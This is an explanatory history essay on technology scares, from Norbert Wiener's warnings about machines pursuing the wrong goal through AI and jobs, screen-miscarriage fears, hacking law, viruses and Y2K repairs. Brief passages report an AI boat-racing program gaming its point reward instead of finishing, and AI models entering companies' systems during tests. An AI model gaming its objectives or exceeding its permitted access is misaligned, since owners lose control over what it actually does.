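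Such machines also work much faster than people, so someone with the power to stop one may learn too late that it needs stopping. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might sacrifice the country to win on points. Wiener compared this to "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt in time should first check that they have given it the goal they actually want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

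Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied that a machine is not a genie and has no will of its own. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes him as saying that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". This doesn't answer the bottle factory example, because a machine without a will can still ruin the factory's owner if its instructions leave out something he cares about. A better reply would have been that the owner of a real factory in 1960 would have noticed the bottles piling up and stepped in. Wiener's danger requires a machine that is powerful and either too fast or too hard to understand for people to correct it, and few machines were like that then.

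Wiener kept this danger separate from unemployment. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview U.S. News & World Report published in February 1964, he said that computers would take many more jobs and that society would have to stop valuing people by the work they did. When the interviewer turned to military decisions, Wiener said that a computer with the wrong definition of victory could "win the war technically and destroy everything".

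The low unemployment of the late 1960s showed that the economy could find other work for most people. It did not test whether machines do what their owners intend, since the bottle factory could bankrupt its owner even in a country with full employment. Evidence against Wiener would have to show that people can easily specify what they want, or can reliably stop a machine that pursues something else. Some later evidence supports him. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and the boat went round in circles hitting the same targets without finishing the race. The program had followed its instructions in a way its makers did not want, which is the kind of failure alignment research tries to prevent.

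### AI and jobs in 2026

AI has revived the fear for jobs. The Irish column that dismisses talk of killer machines cites a survey in which 71 percent of respondents were worried about their jobs, and accepts this worry as reasonable.

Studies published in 2026 disagree about whether AI is already reducing young people's job prospects. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that American employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. France's central bank reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests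 that something else was at least partly responsible.

The American and French results resemble what the commission described in 1966, when technology helped determine which workers lost out while total employment held up. A company can also stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, so the people harmed may be those who never get a first job.

Historians and economists disagree about how useful the 1960s are as a guide to AI. The historian Andrew Meade McGee, in *Confronting Automation*, calls the mood of the time an "automation panic". Aaron Benanav, in *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), sees it as one of many recurring waves of predictions about automation. He blames weak demand for workers mainly on slow economic growth, much as the commission did.

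The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo give a reason to doubt that the postwar pattern will last. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they estimated that between 1947 and 1987 new kinds of work created demand for labour about as fast as automation removed it. Over the next thirty years, automation sped up and the creation of new work slowed. Carl Benedikt Frey, in *The Technology Trap* (2019), compares the computer age with the early Industrial Revolution, when many workers waited decades for higher wages.

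Much of the disagreement depends on whether people will still have an advantage over machines in the work that growth creates. White-collar workers rose from 35 percent of the American workforce in 1947 to 44 percent in 1964, and computers could then do only a small part of their work. If AI can do most office work, both old and new, extra spending may raise output without creating many jobs, and the commission's remedy would be much less effective. The commission did not consider that possibility because Congress had asked it to look only ten years ahead.

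## Personal computers as a danger to health, children and security

The computers that worried Congress in 1964 belonged to companies, universities and governments. By the early 1980s people had computers on their desks and were buying them for their homes, and the fears became more personal. People worried that computers might frighten or enslave their users, cause miscarriages, let teenagers into military systems, destroy everyone's files or bring pornography to children. The outcomes varied widely. Researchers looked hard for miscarriages caused by screens and found little sign of them, while computer crime became far worse than most people imagined in 1983.

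### Computerphobia

In December 1980 *Discover* magazine described many Americans as "computerphobes". According to Discover's *Look Back*, they feared that computers would destroy privacy and eliminate jobs. A 1983 cover story in *Personal Computing*, which Nextgov's *Remember ‘Computerphobia?’* (2015) quotes, listed smaller fears, including breaking the machine and looking stupid.

Psychologists and officials then became alarmed by people's fear of computers, because they thought those who avoided the machines would miss out on jobs and hold back the economy. According to Magid, Sanford Weinberg and Mark Fuerst estimated in 1984 that about 5 percent of people had a severe phobia of computers, with symptoms such as nausea, dizziness and high blood pressure.

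Most researchers measured computerphobia with questionnaires. *Fear of Falling Behind and the Medicalization of Computer Attitudes* (Sanvitale, 2019) describes the usual method, in which people rated how far they agreed with short statements about computers, for instance on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of the statements that counted as negative were opinions about society, such as that computers are dehumanizing or that power would end up with a technological elite. Someone could hold both opinions without feeling anxious about using a computer. Many of the researchers accepted that most of their subjects did not have an anxiety disorder as psychiatrists define it.

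From 1985 to 1988 the US Department of Education paid for a Computerphobia Reduction Program, at first for students and later for university teachers too. Psychologists treated computerphobia with relaxation, practice at the computer and training in replacing negative thoughts. Larry Rosen, who helped lead the program, later wrote that students "did not flock in droves" to its offices.

Sanvitale argues that this research treated criticism of computers as a personal ailment, expected only users to change, and ignored the possibility that engineers had designed the machines badly. By the 1990s "computerphobia" had gone out of fashion. Icons and the mouse had largely replaced typed commands by then, and more people had grown up with computers, so either better design or familiarity could explain the decline. Academic interest lasted longer, and Powell's *Computer anxiety* (2013) reviewed 276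 articles on the subject.

### Computer addiction

Journalists also worried about people who liked computers too much. *Danger*, a press article from the period, described "micro-junkies" who might spend years polishing a program with little interest in using it. In 1989, Margaret Shotton, a researcher at Loughborough in England, published one of the first studies of such people.

Shotton advertised for people who considered themselves dependent on computers, and 106 took part. Most were men, with an average age of about 30, and they spent an average of 38 hours a week at a computer. She gave them psychological tests and compared them with other computer owners and with people who had no computer. She concluded that they were much like other keen hobbyists, and that computers had not made sociable people reclusive, because those who became dependent would have been isolated anyway.

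Accounts of the book differ on what their partners thought. Cassell, Washbrook and Eliasz (1990), in *Book reviews*, report that partners generally saw bad effects, particularly on social relationships. King, Delfabbro and Griffiths, in *Recent innovations in video game addiction research and theory*, describe the spouses as understanding and supportive.

Since Shotton's volunteers had diagnosed themselves, her study couldn't show how common addiction was, or even whether the volunteers were addicted. In the late 1990s a writer in Psychiatric Times knew of nobody who had interviewed a random sample of people about their computer use. Some psychologists in the 1990s replaced "gambling" with "video game playing" in the official criteria for pathological gambling. Other researchers looked at how long people played and what they neglected, instead of whether they had lost control. King and colleagues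 suspect that this is why some studies classed more than 10 percent of adolescents as addicted. In 2007 Charlton and Danforth tested 442 online players and found that some criteria, such as preoccupation with the game, also applied to healthy enthusiasts.

In 2019 the World Health Organization added "gaming disorder" to its classification of diseases. The diagnosis requires that people lose control over their gaming and continue despite serious harm. Some researchers still dispute the diagnosis, but it gave official support to a narrow version of the fear that computers are addictive, long after the broader version had faded.

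### Screens and miscarriage

In 1980 people learned of a cluster of birth defects among the children of women who worked at the *Toronto Star* with video display terminals (VDTs), the computer screens of the time. About a dozen clusters were reported in all. *Miscarriage and Video Display Terminals* (Foster, 1993) lists several. Eight of 12 pregnancies went wrong at a Sears, Roebuck office in Dallas, seven of 13 at an Air Canada office in Montreal, and all five at a hospital in Vancouver. American health officials confirmed the Dallas cluster but could not link it to the VDTs.

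Chance produces many clusters like these. About one pregnancy in five ends in miscarriage, so the probability that at least eight of any 12 do is about 1 in 1,700. Foster puts the number of North American women using VDTs at 10 million. If one in 20 of them became pregnant in a given year, there would be enough pregnancies for about 42,000 groups of 12, and about 24 of those groups would have at least as many miscarriages as the Dallas group by chance alone. The public would hear about some of these clusters but not about the thousands of offices with ordinary miscarriage rates.

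It was also unclear how a screen could cause a miscarriage. People first suspected X-rays, which some colour televisions had given off in the 1960s, but government inspectors tested thousands of terminals and could seldom detect any. They then suspected the weak magnetic fields around the screens. In 1982 a team led by José Delgado reported that fields of similar strength deformed chick embryos. Four other teams failed to repeat the result. The US Office of Naval Research then paid for six laboratories to run the experiment with identical equipment. Four found no significant effect, one found a borderline increase in deformities, and one found a clear increase, though smaller than Delgado's. Foster considers chicken eggs too unlike human embryos for anyone to infer much from these experiments about the risk to women.

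The most widely publicised evidence came in 1988 from Marilyn Goldhaber and two colleagues at Kaiser Permanente, a health-care organisation in California. They compared 460 women who had miscarried with 1,123 who had given birth normally. Among women who had used a VDT for more than 20 hours a week in the first three months of pregnancy, the odds of miscarriage (the number of pregnancies that miscarry divided by the number that do not) were 1.8 times as high as among women who had not used one.

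Goldhaber's team had surveyed the women by post about their screen use, up to three years later. By then the supposed danger was well known, and women who had miscarried may have been more likely to remember or report using a VDT. The researchers raised this possibility themselves, but Foster complains that the press usually left out their reservations.

Schnorr, Grajewski and colleagues, who worked mainly at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a US government agency, studied telephone operators at two companies for *Investigation of Spontaneous Abortion Among Video Display Terminal Users* (1991). Directory assistance operators looked up numbers on VDTs all day. General operators did similar work under similar pressure, but read numbers from small displays that were not VDTs. The researchers used payroll records, rather than memory, to determine how many hours each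 woman had worked during each stage of pregnancy.

The researchers interviewed 2,430 women. Of these, 730 had a total of 882 pregnancies that met the study's conditions. The miscarriage rate was 14.8 percent among pregnancies with VDT use and 15.9 percent among the rest. After adjusting for smoking, alcohol and other factors, the odds ratio for miscarriage with VDT use was 0.93. The rate was 15.4 percent among women who used a VDT for more than 25 hours a week and 15.6 percent among women who never used one. The data did show a higher risk for heavy smokers and women with thyroid disorders, so the method could detect at least some real dangers.

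They also found that self-reports of VDT use were unreliable. About 52 percent of the general operators who had not used a VDT while pregnant said they had, probably because they mistook their own equipment for one. Such mistakes tend to hide a real effect if they are random. They would produce a false effect, as may have happened in the Kaiser study, only if women who had miscarried made them more often than other women.

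*Spontaneous abortion among women using video display terminals* (1990) drew on 24,352 pregnancy outcomes among Danish office workers, and a Finnish team measured the magnetic fields of the terminals. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work from the International Labour Organization, gives these results for the four studies:

| Study | Miscarriages and other pregnancies compared | Source for screen use | Odds ratio (95% margin of error) |
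|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser, 1988 | 460 and 1,123 | Questionnaire by post | 1.8 (1.2 to 2.8) |
| Denmark, 1990 | 1,371 and 1,699 | Questionnaire by post | 0.94 (0.77 to 1.14) |
| US telephone operators, 1991 | 136 and 746 | Company records | 0.93 (0.63 to 1.38) |
| Finland, 1992 | 191 and 394 | Employment records and field measurements | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.6) |

The evidence is reassuring, but comparing the two groups of American operators could not show whether the fields that mains electricity produces were harmful, because both groups received similar doses. The Finnish team did compare different doses, and found that the odds of miscarriage were 3.4 times as high among women whose terminals had the strongest fields. The margin of error is very wide, from 1.4 to 8.6, and the ILO Encyclopaedia notes that only a small proportion of screens may have had such strong fields. Of the ten studies of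 miscarriage it reviews, only the Kaiser and Finnish ones found a statistically significant increase, and none of the eight studies of birth defects did. In *Work with video display terminals and the risk of reduced birthweight*, Grajewski, Schnorr and colleagues later examined 713 births among the American operators and found no increase in underweight babies.

Manufacturers responded with low-emission screens, encouraged by voluntary limits Sweden issued in 1990. Other companies sold radiation shields. Foster thinks the alarm distracted people from more serious problems, including glare, bad seating, painful wrists and the fact that many clerical workers "simply have lousy jobs". Radiation shields would not help typists who had good reason to feel ill at a VDT because their employers counted every keystroke.

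### *WarGames* and the law against hacking

In the film *WarGames*, released in June 1983, a teenager looking for new computer games dials into an American military computer by mistake. He starts what he thinks is a game called Global Thermonuclear War, and the machine, which can't tell the game from a real war, almost launches the country's missiles.

President Reagan watched the film at Camp David the weekend it opened. *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war by the journalist Fred Kaplan, describes how Reagan asked General John Vessey, his senior military adviser, whether the events in the film could really happen. Vessey looked into it for a week and replied that the problem was "much worse than you think". In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on protecting government computers, which gave the National Security Agency a leading role.

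Congress also had a real case to consider. That summer the FBI had caught the 414s, a group of young men from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including some at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and a New York cancer hospital, often by using default passwords that nobody had changed. In September 1983 a House subcommittee watched a clip from *WarGames* and heard testimony from Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the group. The following year a House committee wrote in a report that the film's depiction of automatic dialling was realistic.

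Congress passed a narrow law on computer crime in 1984 and expanded it in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The 1986 act made it a federal crime to commit fraud by breaking into certain computers, to damage data on them, or to trade in stolen passwords. It mainly covered government and bank computers, and crimes involving computers in more than one state.

The break-in in *WarGames* was much more realistic than the threat of a missile launch. A teenager could get into a poorly protected computer by telephone, but he could not launch missiles, because people had to receive and authenticate a launch order. The film's premise that a computer exercise could be mistaken for a real attack had some basis. In November 1979 a training scenario of a massive Soviet attack appeared on the live screens of the American warning centre, and officers had to check with radar stations to confirm that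 there was no attack.

Hackers did break into military computers, too. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who helped run the computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, investigated a 75-cent error in the accounts and traced it to a hacker in West Germany. The hacker had tried to break into about 450 computers, many of them military, and got into more than 30. He and his associates sold what they found to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service.

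The response also had drawbacks. Later amendments extended the 1986 act to almost any computer on the internet, and critics objected that its vague ban on unauthorised access let prosecutors threaten people with disproportionate penalties. Aaron Swartz, an activist who had downloaded millions of academic articles, faced a possible sentence of decades in prison when he killed himself in 2013. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in 2021.

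### The Michelangelo virus

A computer virus is code that copies itself from one program or disk to another. Michelangelo, which researchers discovered in 1991, spread on floppy disks. It did nothing noticeable until 6 March, the artist's birthday, when an infected PC would overwrite part of its hard disk if someone switched it on. The danger became news in January 1992, when the manufacturer Leading Edge admitted it had shipped about 500 infected computers.

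John McAfee, whose company sold antivirus software, told reporters that the virus might have infected from 50,000 to 5 million computers. Many news reports used the higher number. Companies rushed to check their computers, some antivirus firms gave away detection programs, and some people left their computers off on 6 March or changed the date on the clock. Later estimates of the number of computers that had lost data worldwide ranged from about 10,000 to 20,000.

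The forecast counted infections and the later estimates counted losses, so the comparison is not quite fair. People who removed the virus in time avoided the damage, so the preparedness paradox might explain why there was so little. But it can't justify the higher figure of 5 million infections. If that many machines had carried the virus and no more than 20,000 lost data, people would have had to protect at least 99.6 percent of them within a few weeks, although many owners had no antivirus software. With 50,000 infections, they would have had to protect only 60 to 80 percent, which is believable.

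Evidence from offices also counts against the figure of 5 million, which would have been several percent of the world's PCs. In the early 1990s, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM monitored a sample of several hundred thousand business PCs and recorded only about one virus incident of any kind per thousand machines per quarter.

McAfee had an obvious interest in selling protection, and his company went public that October. Still, his lower figure was reasonable, and the journalists who ignored it share the blame. It also made sense to worry about a virus that destroyed data on a fixed date. On 26 April 1999 another such virus, CIH or Chernobyl, damaged hundreds of thousands of computers in South Korea and Turkey.

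### "Cyberporn"

*Time* put the word "Cyberporn" on its cover for 3 July 1995, above a picture of a shocked child at a keyboard. The article relied on a study by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, which the *Georgetown Law Journal* had just published. Rimm reported on 917,410 pictures, stories and film clips, and found that 83.5 percent of the images in certain newsgroups on Usenet, a large collection of public discussion groups, were pornographic.

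The *Georgetown Law Journal*, which students edit, published the study without review by specialists. Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak, who studied internet commerce at Vanderbilt University, and Mike Godwin, a lawyer for the civil liberties group Electronic Frontier Foundation, soon criticized it in detail. Almost all of the 917,410 items came from private bulletin boards for adults, which customers paid to dial into and which were not part of the internet. The 83.5 percent figure applied only to a small group of newsgroups devoted to images.

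*Time*'s own article contained the numbers needed to put this in proportion. Image groups accounted for about 3 percent of Usenet messages, and Usenet for 11.5 percent of internet traffic. Multiplying the three shares gives

0.835 × 0.03 × 0.115 ≈ 0.003,

or about 0.3 percent of the internet. The calculation is rough, because a picture takes up far more space than a typical message, but the true share was nowhere near 83.5 percent. Rimm had also looked at 11,576 sites on the World Wide Web and found sexual images on nine of them.

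The errors grew as people repeated the study's findings. On 26 June, Senator Charles Grassley told the Senate that 83.5 percent of 900,000 images, all on the internet, were pornographic, a claim that combined two unrelated numbers. *Time* reported the criticisms three weeks after its cover story.

The campaign for a law began before Rimm's study appeared. On 14 June the Senate had voted 84 to 16 for Senator James Exon's Communications Decency Act, after Exon showed colleagues a blue folder of pornography that his staff had collected from the internet. President Clinton signed the act in February 1996. It set a penalty of up to two years in prison for anyone who knowingly sent "indecent" material to a person under 18, or displayed "patently offensive" material where a minor could see it.

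In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, decided in June 1997, the Supreme Court struck down both provisions. Their terms were vague. Websites then also had no reliable way to check a visitor's age, so the law would have silenced much speech that adults had a right to. The justices also noted that parents could use filtering software. Two of the nine would have kept the ban for cases where the sender knew that every recipient was a minor.

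Rimm's figures were badly misleading, but children did come across pornography as more of them went online. In a national survey in 1999 and 2000, a quarter of Americans aged 10 to 17 who regularly used the internet had seen unwanted sexual pictures online in the past year. Five years later, about a third had. Seeing the pictures did not necessarily harm them, and many said they were not upset. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, partly because the internet and methods of checking ages had changed so much since the 1990s.

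### Harms tested and harms misdated

A fear can fail to come true because the harm does not exist or because the conditions for it have not yet arrived. Miscarriage caused by computer screens is the clearest example of a harm that researchers tested for and did not find. Millions of women had already used VDTs for years, so careful comparisons would have revealed an increase in miscarriages as large as the clusters suggested. The danger from hackers and viruses was real, but people who expected a disaster in 1983 or 1992 expected it too early.

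On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the Morris worm onto the internet. A worm is a program that spreads between computers without anyone carrying a disk or opening a file. This one exploited flaws in common software and guessed weak passwords. Morris seems to have wanted it to spread unnoticed. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris worried that administrators would fake the answer, so he programmed it to install itself one time in seven even when the check found a copy. That was far too often, and machines filled up with copies until they were unusable.

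The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers, a tenth of the internet, was a guess based on another guess, that the internet had 60,000 machines. The worm destroyed no files, and most sites recovered within days. The government responded by funding a centre at Carnegie Mellon to coordinate the defence against such attacks. In 1990 a jury convicted Morris under the 1986 act, and he received three years' probation, community service and a fine of $10,050.

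In May 2017 a worm called WannaCry used a flaw in Windows to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. It was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand money to unlock them. WannaCry disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, and the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, estimated that hospitals cancelled some 19,000 appointments and operations. In 2021 the operator of the largest fuel pipeline on the American east coast shut it for several days because of another ransomware attack.

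The idea of ransomware was nearly three decades old by 2017. In December 1989 Joseph Popp, an American biologist, posted some 20,000 floppy disks that offered information about AIDS but also scrambled the names of the user's files and demanded $189. Victims had to send the money to a post office box in Panama, which was slow and easy to trace. By 2017 hospitals and pipelines depended on networked computers, and criminals could collect payment in bitcoin. Few of those conditions existed in the early 1990s, so quiet years then could not show that such attacks would stay harmless. Intruders can now also be AI models, as Anthropic, Google and Meta confirmed in 2026 when they said that models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

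The claim that a failed prediction was only early needs evidence. For computer attacks there was plenty by 1992, because Stoll's hacker, the Morris worm and Popp's disks had all shown that an attack could work. Supporters of the miscarriage theory had nothing comparable after a decade of looking. A forecast can also be wrong about a real danger. McAfee's figure of 5 million was for a particular virus in a particular month, so ransomware in 2017 does not make it correct.

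### Orben's cycle of technology panics

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) tries to explain why people keep going through scares like these without getting better at judging them. She is mainly concerned with fears about children's leisure, and begins with radio plays, which many parents today would be delighted for their children to listen to. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the several hundred children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films.

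Orben divides the cycle into four stages:

1. **Panic creation.** A technology becomes popular, and children spend a lot of time on it. People assume that it affects everyone who uses it in the same way and that society can do little to steer it, and they blame it for whatever already worries them about the young. Alarm spreads as a moral panic, out of proportion to the harm.
2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians win attention by standing up to an industry on behalf of children, which may be easier than dealing with poverty or bad schools. They then ask scientists for the answers, and scientists gain funding and prestige.
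3. **Wheel reinvention.** Researchers have no accepted theory of how technologies affect people, so they start again with a crude question, such as whether comics cause delinquency. Over several years they learn to ask which children, which content and which uses matter, and whether unhappy children simply use the technology more.
4. **No progress, then a new panic.** The answers come too late to guide policy. Another technology arrives, attention moves to it, and people forget most of what the researchers learned.

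Computer addiction is a good example of this. Shotton had to begin with volunteers who had diagnosed themselves as addicted, and a decade later researchers still lacked a random sample. When video games and the internet became the main concern, psychologists argued again about how to tell an addict from an enthusiast. Researchers studying smartphones and social media have since faced much the same question.

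The other scares fit Orben's account less well. In 1995 the Senate voted before it had any serious research on online pornography, so it did not outsource the question to science. Research on VDTs moved steadily from anecdotes about clusters to questionnaires, then to payroll records and measured fields. Within about ten years it had largely answered the question. Computer security specialists have also accumulated knowledge, and the response centre set up after the Morris worm became a model for others around the world. Orben chose examples in which research seemed to repeat itself without making progress, so her account can't show how often that happens.

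Orben proposes that researchers stop treating each technology as a separate subject. They could study what it lets people do, such as communicate without seeing each other, and apply the results to later technologies with the same feature. They should also specify which users and what period they mean, say how large an effect is, and share their data. She thinks governments should act before the evidence is complete, monitor the results and correct their mistakes. Her advice to governments draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's harmful effects are obvious, society depends on it too much to change it easily.

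Researchers may, however, start again with each technology because the technologies really are different. Studies of radio drama could not have shown whether a VDT's magnetic field causes miscarriages, and the answer for VDTs does not settle the question for mobile phones, which emit much higher frequencies. In her article, Orben writes that new technologies share more similarities than differences with old ones, but she also accepts that the past is often too different from the future to predict a new technology's effects.

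The objection is stronger against reusing findings than against reusing methods. Schnorr's team knew nothing in advance about how screens affect pregnancy, but they knew that memories are unreliable and that a fair comparison needs women in similar jobs. Psychologists studying computer addiction could likewise have learned from the weaknesses of Preston's work on radio. Orben does not claim that every fear in her cycle is false, and she expects that someone will eventually invent a technology that does serious harm. If researchers have to start from nothing when that happens, their answers may come too late to prevent the harm.

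## The Y2K bug, its repair and what failed

The Y2K bug had a cause that any programmer could explain and a known date, unlike the harms people feared from screens and computer games. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so 1999 became 99 and 2000 would become 00. *New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026) gives the example of a program that calculates the age of someone born in 1950.

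| Current year | With four digits | With two digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1999 − 1950 = 49 | 99 − 50 = 49 |
| 2000 | 2000 − 1950 = 50 | 00 − 50 = −50 |

In 2000, a program that calculated ages from two-digit years and ignored minus signs would get 50 for someone born in 1950, which is right by luck. For someone born in 1970, it would get 70 instead of 30.

A system that produced such a number might carry on as usual, because the date didn't matter to its task. It might store the wrong number and corrupt its records, or it might stop working. Loeb writes that it was nearly impossible to predict which would happen to a particular system, so people had to check them all.

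Leap years caused more faults. A year divisible by 100 is not a leap year unless it is also divisible by 400, so 2000 had a 29 February although 1900 did not. Programmers who knew only the first half of the rule left 29 February 2000 out of their programs. According to DVIDS's *Y2K*, an article from the US military's news service, Pentagon tests found almost as many leap-year faults as faults from the change of century.

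### Why programmers used two digits

Early business computers read data from punched cards with little room on them, and memory was expensive. Invention & Technology's *Why You Need To Understand Y2k* estimates that dates took up as much as 3 percent of all computer data, and that leaving out the "19" saved about 1 percent of storage. The article calls this saving rational, but finds it harder to explain why the habit lasted after memory became cheap. In 1991 a consulting firm was still installing a new system with two-digit years for an American retail chain, and both companies were satisfied with it.

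Official standards helped keep two-digit years in use. According to a 1999 timeline in Time, Robert Bemer, who had helped create the programming language COBOL, and 47 other computer scientists began lobbying in 1960 for four-digit years. In 1967 the White House told the National Bureau of Standards to settle the matter, and the bureau kept two digits under pressure from the Pentagon. Its November 1968 standard, FIPS PUB 4, set a six-digit date for data exchange but allowed four-digit years when the information covered more than one century.

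The American National Standards Institute issued its own standard, X3.30, in 1971. A draft printed in January 1970, American National Standards Committee X3's *Representation for Calendar Date for Machine-to-Machine Data Interchange*, normally used two digits for the year and allowed four as an exception, so 1 July 1967 became 670701. The final version seems to have made four digits the default and allowed people to shorten them to two. Loeb treats both standards as specifying six-digit dates, which fits the federal one better. Both standards officially allowed programmers to save space by using two-digit years.

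Bemer's first published warning was easy to miss. His article *What's the Date?* (1971) is mostly about writing the year before the month and day. In a note near the end, he advises "extreme caution" in shortening the year for use by machines, but doesn't mention the year 2000. In July 1970 he had himself drafted a directive to convert files at his employer, General Electric, to a six-digit date, because computers could sort dates more easily with the year first. He first warned explicitly about 2000 in 1979, when he wrote in the magazine *Interface Age* that a program with two-digit years "may fail from ambiguity in the year 2000". *Programming Paradigms* in Dr. Dobb's reports that he later came out of retirement to create a repair product, long after these warnings.

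### How organisations repaired their systems

Remediation, the work of finding, correcting and testing the date faults, usually went through these steps:

1. Staff made an inventory of every program, file and device that used dates. Many organisations discovered that their existing lists were wrong or that they had none.
2. Managers decided which systems they could not do without, and whether to repair, replace or abandon each one.
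3. Programmers corrected the dates, either by expanding them to four digits or by "windowing", which means inferring the century from the two digits.
4. Testers ran the repaired systems with dates in 2000, ideally together with the other systems that exchanged data with them.
5. Managers wrote contingency plans for whatever might still fail, such as working by hand or keeping extra staff on duty overnight.

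Expanding years to four digits was the lasting solution, but it meant changing every stored date and every program that read one. Windowing left the stored data alone and added a rule to the program for interpreting two-digit years. With a "pivot year" of 30, for example, the program reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029, and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. It can then correctly calculate that a person born in 1950 turns 50 in 2000.

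A window covers only a hundred years, however. The same program would treat someone born in 1925 as born in 2025 and give their age in 2000 as −25. On 1 January 2030 it would read the new year as 1930, and the original fault would return. Two organisations could also choose different pivots. If one used 30 and the other 50, the first would read the year 40 as 1940 and the second would read it as 2040. A similar limit affected Splunk, a widely used program for analysing computer logs, which stopped recognising two-digit years in January 2020 unless its users had installed an update.

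The quickest fix was to set a computer's clock back, often by 28 years, after which the days of the week and the leap years repeat. This too only postponed the problem. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, says in one passage that "most" foreign repairs were done this way, but in another says only that "many" countries and organisations used the method.

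People also worried about embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, pumps and medical devices, which were numerous and hard to inspect. In late 1998 and early 1999, the usual forecast was that 2 to 3 percent of them would fail. By the last months of 1999, analysis of test results suggested that only 0.001 percent would fail, which meant the earlier forecast was 2,000 to 3,000 times too high.

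### What governments did

In 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study of the problem and urged President Clinton to put someone in charge of federal repairs. The House of Representatives held its first hearing the same year. That March, DCRT (1996), the computing division of the National Institutes of Health, told its users that fewer than a thousand working days remained. It quoted an estimate by the consultancy Gartner that a medium-sized company with 8,000 programs would have to spend about $4 million.

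Most of the political effort came in the last two years. Clinton appointed John Koskinen to lead a council that coordinated the work of federal agencies and industries. The Senate set up its special committee in April 1998, which held 35 hearings. Companies were reluctant to admit problems for fear of lawsuits, so in October 1998 Congress limited their liability for statements about Y2K made in good faith. Another law in July 1999 discouraged frivolous lawsuits.

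Other countries started later. About 120 sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on Y2K in December 1998, and Koskinen later said that probably half of them "weren't sure why they were there". More than 170 countries attended the second meeting six months later, and by then nearly all had begun serious national repairs. The World Bank paid for an international centre where governments could share what they had learned.

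### Official forecasts and predictions of collapse

Clinton told the National Academy of Sciences in July 1998 that an unrepaired Y2K bug might cause only "a rash of annoyances", but might also affect electric power. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem published the fullest official forecast, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, in February 1999. The report's predictions also ranged from minor problems to serious ones.

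The committee did not expect a long nationwide blackout, although only about half of electric utilities had finished their repairs by December 1998. It thought local and regional power cuts were possible, especially in areas served by small rural companies. It expected telephones and cash machines to work. It was more worried about health care, because over 90 percent of doctors' offices had not yet dealt with the problem. One survey found that more than 40 percent of 14 million small businesses planned to do nothing about it. The committee expected the worst trouble abroad, and cited Gartner's estimate that Venezuela and Saudi Arabia, two large oil suppliers to the United States, were 12 to 18 months behind.

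The committee admitted that it could not tell how extensive the disruption would be. Its information came largely from organisations reporting on themselves, which it compared to letting students grade their own tests. It repeated a comparison of Y2K to a winter storm and suggested that people keep copies of their financial records.

Some public predictions were far more extreme. Gary North, an American religious writer, told readers of his website to expect the banks and the electricity grid to collapse. Other people stocked food and prepared to live without banks or electricity. The committee wrote that it had "no data to suggest" a nationwide social or economic collapse, and that planes would not fall out of the sky. It complained that even reputable journalists either gave too much attention to a handful of survivalists or treated Y2K as a hoax to sell computers. Some forecasts fell between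 those of the officials and North. The economist Edward Yardeni, for example, put the chance of a global recession at 70 percent.

Official forecasts were therefore much milder than the predictions people now tend to remember, but they were still too gloomy, particularly about other countries.

### What it cost

Nobody knows exactly how much the world spent, because organisations never agreed on a method of counting. Many simply assumed one dollar for every line of program code. The Senate committee's final report collects the main estimates:

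| Spending covered | Estimate | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | Office of Management and Budget |
| US government and business | About $100 billion | Department of Commerce |
| United States | $134 billion | International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm |
| United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner |
| World | $320 billion | IDC |
| World | $500 billion | A *Newsweek* journalist |

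The federal figure is the most reliable because agencies reported regularly to the budget office, though the committee rounds it up to $8.5 billion elsewhere in the same report. The Pentagon accounted for $3.6 billion of it. The Commerce Department's $100 billion is about $360 per American, and the highest national estimate is more than twice as large. Gartner also sold advice about Y2K, which gave it some incentive to estimate high.

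Organisations spent much of the money on things they would have needed anyway. The Commerce Department noted in November 1999 that some companies were buying new hardware and software earlier than planned, and a large share of Y2K spending came out of existing computer budgets. The estimates therefore overstate the extra cost of the bug, though nobody has worked out by how much.

### The spy satellites

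The most serious failure the Pentagon confirmed was at a ground station of the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs American spy satellites. A computer there failed at midnight Greenwich time, 7 p.m. on New Year's Eve in Washington. The station could not process the information the satellites sent, though operators never lost control of them.

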